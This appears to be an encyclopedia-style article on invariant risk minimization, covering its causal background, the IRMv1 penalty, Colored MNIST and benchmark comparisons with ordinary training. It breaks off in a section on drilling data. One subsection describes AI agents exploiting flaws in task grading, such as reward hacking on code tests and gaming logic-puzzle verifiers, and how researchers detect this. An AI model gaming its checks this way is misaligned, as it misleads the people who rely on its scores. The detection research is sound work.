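# Invariant risk minimization: where it fails, and what that means for detecting exploits

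## Before 2019: learning what stays the same across environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to fix a common failure, where a model does well on data resembling its training data and badly on anything else. From 2020 on, other researchers proved that IRM can keep patterns it should discard, and in benchmark comparisons, ordinary training has usually done as well. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now accepts in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training. The underlying idea is older than IRM, and it has lately come up in detecting AI agents that cheat on their tasks.

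### Risk, environments and ordinary training

A predictor f takes an input X, say a photograph, and guesses a label Y, say the animal in it. A loss function ℓ scores each guess, with higher scores for worse guesses. An environment is one source or condition of data with its own probability distribution: one camera, one hospital, one country. The risk of a predictor in environment e is its expected loss there:

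Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has every photograph the camera could take. Practitioners instead pool the examples they have and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is what "ordinary training" means from here on.

ERM depends on future data following the same distribution as the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) illustrates this with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Requests from the public are harder for the program than new UN documents because they use different words, at different frequencies, and in looser constructions. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift. Researchers can easily overlook it because they usually shuffle their data before splitting off a test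 set. The creators of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers across the training and test sets, which made the sets alike and erased the record of what varied from writer to writer.

### Cows, camels and the background

The field's stock example is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

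They also measured the effect at scale, using photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Each camera stays put, so its background hardly changes. A classifier trained at ten of the sites mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from sites it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the gap.

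Newer models have a milder form of the problem. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared how well five families of current vision models recognise objects beside things they usually appear with and beside things they rarely do. Scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower in the unusual pairings. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

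Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model must tell cows from camels using pictures from two countries, each a separate environment. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from the first country and 90% of those from the second. Suppose that each country supplies as many camels as cows, and that 20% of the camels in the first and 10% in the second also stand on grass. Then the rule "green means cow" is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. ERM trains on the pooled pictures, where the rule is right 85% of the time, and if colour is easier to pick up than the shape of an animal, the model may well rely on colour. In a third country where 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on grass, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

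An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as a cow's shape presumably does. An environmental feature, often called a spurious feature, has a relation to the label that changes between environments. The small difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the training data that grass is environmental. If both countries had photographed 80% of their cows on grass, the background would have looked just as stable as the cow's shape.

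Such features can be less visible than a lawn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

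### A worked example

The IRM paper uses structural equation models, a tool from the study of causation, to explain precisely why some features are stable and others are not. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and independent random noise. The arrow ← in each equation means that changing a cause changes its effect, but not the reverse.

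An intervention replaces one or more recipes and keeps the rest. It might fix a variable's value or increase its noise. Every intervention produces a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow nearly any intervention on the inputs, but the average value of Y given its causes must stay the same, since otherwise past data could not help predict Y. The noise in Y may change within a finite range.

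Their Example 1 has three variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ by least squares, the ordinary way of fitting a line. The result depends on which inputs the fit includes.

| Inputs used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
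|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first rule keeps the same coefficient across environments. With both inputs, the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. Both inputs are noisy readings of Y, with noise of variance σ² in X₁ and 1 in X₂. The best combination weights each reading in proportion to its precision, so weight shifts from X₁ to X₂ as σ² grows.

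ERM on an equal pool of the two environments gives weights of about 0.06 to X₁ and 0.94 to X₂. Its average squared error on the training data is about 0.94, roughly a sixteenth of the error of 15 for the stable rule, which uses X₁ alone. If σ² falls to 0.01, the stable rule's error falls to 0.01, but the ERM rule's error is still about 0.88 because it relies on X₂. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, which the example permits, the ERM prediction is off by about 940,000, while the stable rule's prediction is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst risk over all permitted environments, and Y = X₁ is the only one of these rules for which that risk is finite.

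The case for invariance depends on that standard. Someone who knew that σ² would always lie between 10 and 20, and that nobody would tamper with X₂, should use the ERM rule. An invariant rule is less accurate in familiar conditions and does better only if conditions change enough.

Two remedies already in use in 2019 do not find the stable rule either. One is to minimize the largest error over the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to this problem also satisfies the optimality conditions for some weighted average of the environments' errors, and every such average here favours X₂. The other remedy, from domain adaptation, is to look for features whose own distribution is the same everywhere. The variance of X₁ doubles from one environment to the other, so this criterion would discard X₁, the one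 input whose relation to Y stays fixed.

### Invariant causal prediction

IRM descends directly from invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for fixed relations of this sort in order to discover causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the method, which relies on a known property of causal models. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than Y. If the set of variables omits a cause or includes an effect, the distribution can change. The method therefore searches for sets of variables given which the distribution of Y stays the same across environments, and uses those sets to infer the causes of Y.

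Invariant causal prediction fits a regression of Y on every subset of the inputs, including the empty one. It tests whether each regression's coefficients and the distribution of its residuals (the errors left over) are the same in all environments, and discards the subsets that fail. It returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

The answer is guaranteed to contain no false causes with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate of each test, often 5%. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the answer can contain only true causes, since it includes only variables that appear in every set that passed. The user needs to know which environment each example came from, but not which variables the interventions acted on.

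The method is not guaranteed to find any causes. With a single environment, the empty subset survives, so the method returns no causes. Each added environment can only enlarge the set of causes that can in principle be identified from the data. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, all the causes can be identified if, for instance, each input has at least one environment in which an intervention fixes that input alone, at a value other than its usual mean. In simulations over 100 scenarios, the method kept false discoveries at or below the guaranteed 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some scenario. It was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while a competing method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

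This caution suits a biologist with a short list of candidate genes but doesn't suit images, partly because the number of subsets doubles with every added variable. When the inventors applied the method to yeast, with activity levels for 6,170 genes, they first narrowed the candidates to ten per target gene and then tested only subsets of up to three. A small 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and about 10²³⁶ subsets of them.

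The deeper problem is that no subset of pixels is the right answer, and more computing power would not change that. The same pixel can show a cow's flank in one picture and grass in the next. As Arjovsky and colleagues argue, causation holds between the things in the scene, so a method for images has to construct its variables from the pixels before it can test which of them are stable. IRM attempts this by learning a representation, a function from raw input to features.

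Invariant causal prediction also fails on Example 1. The method requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, but the residuals of the correct rule have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With unlimited data, the tests would reject all four subsets and the method would name no cause. With only a hundred examples from each environment, the result would usually be worse. The doubled variance is easy to detect in a sample of that size, but the residual variances of 0.95 and 0.98 left after predicting Y from X₂ are practically indistinguishable. The method would then usually reject X₁ alone, keep both subsets that contain X₂, and name X₂ as a cause of Y, although Y causes X₂. This does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions rule out changing noise in Y, but it shows that the result of an invariance test depends heavily on which property the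 test requires to stay the same.

### Exploits as environmental features

The distinction between the two kinds of feature suggests a way to catch AI agents that cheat. Geirhos and colleagues had already grouped such cheating with the grass and hospital token examples, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost. An exploit is a way of scoring well that relies on a flaw in the task or its grading and does not achieve what the designer intended. It works only while the flaw is present, much as grass indicates a cow only while photographers keep to pastures. The exploit therefore corresponds to the environmental feature, and the intended solution to the invariant one. To test for an exploit, one can treat each version of a task as an environment, fix or change the suspected flaw in one version, and check whether the agent still succeeds. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff,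 Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles in which a language model must state a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. It renames the trains and checks the same answer again. The rule "it carries a red car" still works, but a list of the eastbound trains by name does not. For programming tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as a code change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. It accepts a new test as a repair only if the reference solution passes that test and the exploit fails it.

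## 2019: the proposal and its first results

IRM learns features and the rule for using them at the same time. To do this, it splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes the features, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. The predictor is written w ∘ Φ, meaning "apply Φ, then w".

### The objective

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once:

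minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)
subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every training environment e

The first line is close to ordinary training because it sums the risk Rᵉ over the training environments. The second line adds a new constraint. For a fixed Φ, w̄ ranges over every classifier that could take Φ's output as input. The argmin is the set of those classifiers with the lowest risk in environment e, and w must belong to that set in each training environment. The problem has two levels because checking a single candidate Φ means solving a smaller training problem in every environment.

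For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier depends only on the average of Y given the features. The constraint then requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in all environments, for every feature value h that occurs in all of them. In Example 1, a representation that keeps only X₁ passes, since the average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments. A representation that keeps only X₂ fails, because the average of Y given X₂ is 0.95 X₂ in one environment and 0.98 X₂ in the other. The scatter around the average can differ between environments, so X₁ passes despite the doubled noise that makes invariant causal prediction reject it. A representation that discards everything also passes, because Y averages zero in both environments. The first line of the objective is meant to favor the more accurate rule.

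### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Neural networks learn by taking small downhill steps on a single loss, which suits a constraint of this kind badly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1, and began by turning the constraint into a penalty:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)]

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much accuracy the method trades for invariance.

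The squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier is an obvious choice for D but a bad one, as Example 1 shows. For least squares, that classifier is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], where Φ stands for the feature vector Φ(X). Suppose the features are X₁ and cX₂, and w puts weight 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Here c controls how much of X₂ the representation keeps, and its right value is zero. When c is tiny but not zero, the best classifier compensates by putting a huge weight on cX₂. The distance therefore grows without bound as c approaches zero and drops to zero only when c reaches it, so downhill steps lead away from the solution.

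The remedy is to leave out the matrix inversion. A least-squares fit solves the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and the new penalty is the squared size of the mismatch between the two sides. It is zero only when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly. Working both penalties out for σ² = 10 gives:

| c | Distance between classifiers | Mismatch in the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
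| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

(Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance penalty approaches zero for large c. In this example it levels off near 0.83, but it still falls as more of X₂ comes through, which is the wrong direction.)

The new penalty has a loophole. Halve every feature and double w, and the predictions stay the same while the penalty falls to a quarter. Repeating the trick brings it as close to zero as one likes. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance. This costs nothing in principle, since Φ can absorb any rescaling of the classifier. For linear predictors they prove that a single number is enough: set w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. A linear rule with coefficients v is then invariant across a set of environments if and only if

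vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e,

where ∇Rᵉ(v) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the risk with respect to each coefficient. In words, no environment's risk would fall if all the coefficients grew or shrank slightly in proportion.

For a rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ in Example 1, the condition works out as

σ²(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0.

This condition can hold at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and v₂² are both zero. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ is 0 or 1, so the only remaining predictors are Y = 0 and Y = X₁. The second has half the squared error of the first, so it minimizes the objective. Two environments are therefore enough to identify Y = X₁ in this example.

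The last step extends the method beyond squared error. For squared error the mismatch in the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the risk with respect to w, and other losses have such a derivative too. IRMv1 is therefore:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²]

The symbol ∇_{w|w=1.0} means the derivative with respect to w, taken at w = 1. The paper calls w a "dummy" classifier because it stays fixed and only defines the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows, its best solutions approach those of the constrained problem with linear classifiers. These solutions can be hard to find because even in the linear case the loss surface has several separate valleys, so the result can depend on where training starts.

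### The linear guarantee

A rule that is invariant across the training environments helps only if it stays invariant in new ones. Theorem 9 of the paper gives conditions under which it does, for linear data. The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ holds hidden invariant features, γ their fixed weights, and ε noise with mean zero that is independent of Z₁. A second group of hidden features, Z₂, may correlate with Z₁ and ε in any way, and the correlations may differ between environments. The learner receives only X, a vector of d numbers that mixes Z₁ and Z₂ linearly and from which a fixed linear map can recover Z₁. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r of the d independent directions of X.

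Suppose there are at least d − r + d/r training environments, and that they lie in what the paper calls linear general position. Then a linear classifier that is optimal on Φ in all the training environments gives an invariant predictor in every permitted environment. General position means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

qₑ = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one for each environment e,

together span more than d − r dimensions.

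In the proof, x is the gap between the learned coefficients and the correct ones. For the classifier to be optimal in environment e, Φ must send qₑ to zero. But Φ can send only d − r dimensions to zero, and if x is nonzero, general position makes the qₑ span more than that, so x must be zero.

With d = 20 inputs and a representation of rank r = 10, the formula gives 20 − 10 + 20/10 = 12 environments. (The definition of general position requires more than this number, while the theorem requires at least this number, so 13 is the safe choice.) A representation that keeps more directions needs fewer environments, and one of rank 1 would need 39. The environments must also have different distributions, so two random halves of one dataset count as one environment. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that general position fails only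 for a set of input covariances of measure zero, so environments that vary in an unstructured way will almost always satisfy it.

The number of environments given by the formula is sufficient but not necessary. For Example 1, with d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives three, but two are enough. A separate proof in October 2020 addressed how few environments linear data can require.

### Synthetic regression

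The first experiment has the same dimensions as the case above. Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged X₁ and X₂ in Example 1 to ten numbers each and drew 1,000 samples from each of three environments, with noise level e = 0.2, 2 and 5. They ran eight set-ups, which varied whether the inputs were scrambled, whether a hidden variable influenced everything, and whether the changing noise was in Y or in X₂. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, as it usually does, so it made small errors on the effects of Y and large ones on the causes.

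Three environments are far fewer than 12, and IRMv1 trained on only two of them. It used the third, e = 5, to choose λ by lowest prediction error. This is an odd criterion in the four set-ups where the noise in Y changes, because it can favour the feature that IRM should drop. In the one-dimensional version without a hidden variable, a rule that puts weight b on X₂ and 1 − b on X₁ has a squared error of 25(1 − b)² + b² at e = 5. That error is lowest at b = 25/26, which puts almost all the weight on X₂, the feature to be dropped. The effect on the choice of λ was limited, because every setting in the experiment's code gives the penalty at least nine times the weight of the ordinary loss, which rules out ERM.

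### Colored MNIST

The second experiment became the standard demonstration of IRM. Colored MNIST turns the handwritten digits into a two-way problem with a misleading colour:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. Each label flips with probability 0.25, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. The colour copies the final label, then flips with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. One colour value prints the digit in red and the other in green.

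Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. The design and percentages are the same as in the cows and camels example, except that the noisy labels guarantee that colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

In this example, the IRMv1 penalty penalizes a rule for being overconfident or underconfident in any environment, because the network outputs log-odds and multiplying them by w makes all its predictions more or less confident. A rule that uses colour and always predicts with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. No single w corrects both, and the squared derivative is about 0.0075 in each. A rule that reads the digit perfectly and predicts with 75% confidence has the right confidence in every environment, so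 its penalty is zero. But its average cross-entropy is 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the colour rule, so λ must exceed about 19 for the digit rule to have the lower total objective.

Arjovsky's thesis gives the following accuracies, with means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
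| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

(One version of the paper has slightly different test figures: 14.6% for ERM, 66.1% for IRM and 72.9% for greyscale.)

The greyscale model is an oracle because someone who already knew that colour was the problem removed it by hand. IRM closed most of the gap between ERM and this oracle using only the difference between the 80% and 90% training environments. It still relied on colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell four points from training to test, while a network that ignored colour would score about the same on both. No rule based on digit class and colour can average more than 85% on the pooled training environments, so ERM, with a training accuracy of 87.4%, must have memorized some of the flipped labels.

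Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the different environments lay closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspected that too few examples fell there to estimate the difference.

The result depended on carefully chosen settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reused the experiment to test a competing penalty, the IRM team found its settings by a random search over 50 trials. The search arrived at λ ≈ 91,257, which took effect at step 190 of 501. Until then the code holds λ at 1, far below the threshold of 19, so the first 190 steps are close to ordinary training. Selecting for accuracy in the training environments could not have produced these values, since ERM scores more than 16 points higher on that measure. A user of IRMv1 therefore needs some other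 rule for choosing λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, later addressed this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They call a method without such a rule incomplete, and do not accept choosing settings on test data as a valid way to benchmark one.

### What the authors left open

Theorem 9 does not cover Colored MNIST, which uses a neural network and flips labels and colours instead of adding noise to them. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a non-linear counterpart but could not state a suitable version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. Arjovsky's thesis contains a non-linear theorem that assumes general position, but he calls the theorem "mostly illustrative". It requires q/p environments for a predictor with q parameters and p-dimensional features. The Colored MNIST network has about 306,000 parameters and a single output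 (p = 1), so the theorem would require about 306,000 environments, but the experiment had two.

Arjovsky and colleagues called the linear count pessimistic too, because it also grows with the size of the representation. A linear representation that kept half the directions of a 784-pixel image would need 394 environments. They cited their experiments as evidence that two are often enough, and the thesis supports this with a theorem for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In Colored MNIST, for almost any two colour-flip probabilities, every representation that satisfies the invariance condition discards the colour. But the theorem requires the average label to match across environments at every feature value, while IRMv1 enforces only a weaker, linear condition.

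"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a conversation between two fictional students, who observe that when people label images, the relation between picture and label is often the same in every environment. ERM may then find the stable rule by itself, given enough data and a large enough model. One of the students also suggests treating episodes of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, as environments, so that the agent keeps only the behaviour that earns reward in all of them.

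The weaker linear condition was the most consequential gap. A representation that outputs zero for every input incurs no penalty, because multiplying zero by any w still gives zero. But if the mean of Y is not zero, a classifier free to output a constant would do better, so the representation is not invariant in the full sense. The ordinary loss rules out this case. Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether other non-invariant predictors might still do well on both the loss and the penalty, and left the question for future work. No stricter penalty was available, since with non-linear classifiers a zero derivative no longer guarantees that w is optimal, and the thesis describes enforcing invariance for them as "a completely open research problem". In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that such predictors exist, using a version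 of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits in which a predictor that still uses colour does well on both terms.

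## Benchmarks from 2020 on: ordinary training is hard to beat

IRM's first results came from small artificial problems with a misleading feature built in. In July 2020, two of its inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, also tested it on photographs and drawings, alongside ordinary training and seven other methods. They were working on domain generalization, which means learning from several environments to perform well in an unseen one. Results in this field were hard to compare because papers used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. Some papers did not explain how they chose settings, so they may have used the test data to do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore wrote DomainBed, software that tests every method under the same conditions.

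### DomainBed

The first release, which is the source of the scores below, has seven datasets:

- Colored MNIST, with its three environments, and Rotated MNIST, where each of six environments turns the digits by a different angle.
- PACS: 9,991 pictures in 7 classes, as art, cartoons, photographs and sketches.
- VLCS: 10,729 photographs in 5 classes, from four older collections.
- Office-Home: 15,588 pictures in 65 classes, as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
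- Terra Incognita: 24,788 wildlife photographs in 10 classes, from four of the camera sites that Beery and colleagues studied.
- DomainNet: 586,575 pictures in 345 classes and six styles, from quick drawings to photographs.

Of the seven rival methods, four try to give features the same distribution in every environment. Of the other three, one puts extra weight on environments with large errors, one blends pairs of examples, and one trains the model to transfer from one training environment to another. On the five datasets of real pictures, every method started from ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large photo collection, and used randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures for training.

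Each experiment hid one environment, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For every method and hidden environment, the software tried 20 random settings. IRM's penalty weight λ ranged from 0.1 to 100,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all, and compared three rules for model selection, the choice among the 20 candidates:

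1. Training-domain validation: set aside a fifth of the examples from each training environment, pool them, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: hold out one training environment, train on the others, measure accuracy on the one held out, and repeat for each. Pick the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training environments.
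3. Test-domain validation, or the oracle: pick the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment. Each method gets 20 looks at this sample, one per setting, at the end of training.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments, in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
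| Colored MNIST | 52.0 / 51.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 58.5 / 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 / 78.1 | 76.8 / 77.2 | 77.8 / 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 / 84.4 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 / 66.6 | 67.3 / 66.7 | 67.1 / 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 / 47.9 | 46.2 / 44.0 | 52.7 / 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 / 35.7 | 40.8 / 35.3 | 41.6 / 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 / 66.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

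With training-domain validation, IRM trails ERM by one point, and most of that gap comes from DomainNet. On average over the other six datasets, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other. IRM leads by 0.7 points on both VLCS and Terra Incognita, but with only three repetitions this is weak evidence of an advantage. With oracle validation, IRM has the higher average only because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, it trails ERM by about 1.8 points.

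None of the other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. On four of the datasets, ERM also outscored the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, training on altered copies of the pictures, and careful tuning, all of which are ordinary ways to improve accuracy on familiar data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews the field and draws the harsher conclusion that earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation.

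IRM has not caught up with ERM on these datasets since. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. The two score about the same when photographs are the hidden environment, but IRM scores six points lower when sketches are. Fishr, the rival penalty from 2021, reaches 85.5% in the same comparison, so penalties in general are not the problem.

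### Why the Colored MNIST result depends on model selection

The Colored MNIST averages in the table hide a split. When the hidden environment is one of the two where colour usually agrees with the label, both methods score about 73% under training-domain validation. One of the two remaining training environments then has the colours reversed, so colour is useless on the pooled data and ERM learns the digits without help. The original experiment hid the reversed environment instead, and there the results in percent are:

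| Model selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Oracle | 30.0 | 65.2 |

All three rules chose from the same random search, so the search did produce IRM networks that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so selecting for accuracy on the training domains favours networks that use colour and undoes the effect of the penalty.

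Leave-one-domain-out selection also fails here, although it looks like a fairer test of generalization. A network trained on the first environment learns the colour rule, which gets a high score because it also works in the second. Holding out one of only two training environments also leaves IRM with a single environment and nothing to compare it with. When the reversed environment is in the training data, selection fails differently. A colour rule learned in one environment then scores 10% or 20% in the other, so a network that guesses looks better. This probably explains why ERM and IRM both scored between 46% and 50% in those cases.

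IRM repeats its 2019 success only with oracle selection, which practitioners cannot use when the test environment is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two alternatives from other researchers. One is to select settings by the method's full loss, including the penalty, and the other is to tune them on a separate dataset and carry them over. Carrying settings over works only if the two datasets are alike in the relevant way. Any selection rule depends on an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments, and the training data cannot confirm that assumption.

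### Hospitals and other real shifts

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, adapted DomainBed to medical data. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, for 30,680 patients in different regions of the United States. The other was to read chest X-rays, with two large collections for training and one from outside the United States for testing. Besides training-domain validation, they tried choosing settings on a separate environment reserved for that purpose, a compromise between training-domain validation and the oracle.

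They also altered the data to create misleading clues. In one experiment they added a column that copied the outcome, with 0%, 10% and 20% of the entries flipped in the three training regions and 90% in the test region. In another they added noise that depended on the outcome to patients' recorded weight, and reversed its direction in the test region. In a third they dropped patients selectively, so that 60% to 80% of the remaining men had died in the training regions and 10% in the test region, with the pattern reversed for women.

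Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table lists ERM's score first and IRM's second. For the weight experiment, it shows the version with the lowest scores.

| Task and shift | Training-domain validation | Separate validation environment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, records unaltered | 0.879 / 0.870 | 0.871 / 0.851 |
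| X-rays, eight findings | 0.862 / 0.857 | 0.845 / 0.846 |
| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 / 0.711 | 0.697 / 0.693 |
| Deaths, copied outcome reversed at test | 0.305 / 0.347 | 0.678 / 0.733 |
| Deaths, noise in weight reversed at test | 0.209 / 0.207 | 0.492 / 0.423 |
| Deaths, link with gender reversed at test | 0.766 / 0.760 | 0.778 / 0.769 |

We can learn little about IRM from the first row, because a model trained on the test region did no better than ERM, which suggests that the region was not really different. The X-rays are a proper test, because training on the foreign hospital's own images gave 0.841 for pneumonia, compared with 0.718 for ERM. IRM recovered none of that difference.

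IRM's best case is the experiment that adds a copy of the outcome to the hospital data as an extra column, much as Colored MNIST adds color to digits. Even there, its lead is smaller than one standard deviation of ERM's five runs, and both methods do far worse than the 0.87 or so that ERM reaches without the extra column. The way settings were chosen mattered much more than the method. Choosing them on a separate validation environment raised both scores by nearly 0.4, while switching from ERM to IRM raised scores by about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues had built that environment to lie between the training and test conditions, with the copied column flipped half the time. Selecting on it therefore worked against models that relied on the column, but a hospital would be unlikely to have such data.

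WILDS, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including satellite images, tissue slides, molecules and written reviews. It started with seven datasets and later grew to ten. Zhang and colleagues report that neither IRM nor CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, improved on ERM on any of the first seven. Both lost more than 10% in accuracy on tissue slides, where the task is to find tumours.

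One explanation is that the penalties narrow the gap between a model's risk in the training environments and its risk in a new one, but raise the training risk too much. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, re-examined the WILDS results. ERM did better than CORAL in new environments on seven of nine problems, although CORAL had the smaller gap on seven of nine, because CORAL's training risk was higher. They found much the same for other methods. Sener and Koltun proposed minimising the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training risk, and this improved CORAL and two other methods on real shifts. It could not help IRM on Colored MNIST, where a model can't give up colour without raising its training risk.

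Real shifts can also hamper IRM even when no misleading feature becomes stronger or weaker. Suppose smoking raises the risk of lung cancer equally everywhere, but one hospital sees many more smokers than another. IRM should still work, because the relation between smoking and cancer is the same at both hospitals. But Wong, Gleason and colleagues found in *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) that it handles such shifts badly when data is limited.

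### Where IRM has won since

IRM won several recent comparisons, but only the one on drilling involved a natural shift. A drill bit can alternately jam and spin, which is called stick-slip and can damage the equipment. Sensors at the bit are expensive, so Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, tried to estimate the severity of stick-slip from measurements at the surface. They trained on six wells and tested on three in other fields. Wells differ in length, equipment and rock, but they assumed that the relation between surface measurements and stick-slip was the same in all of them.

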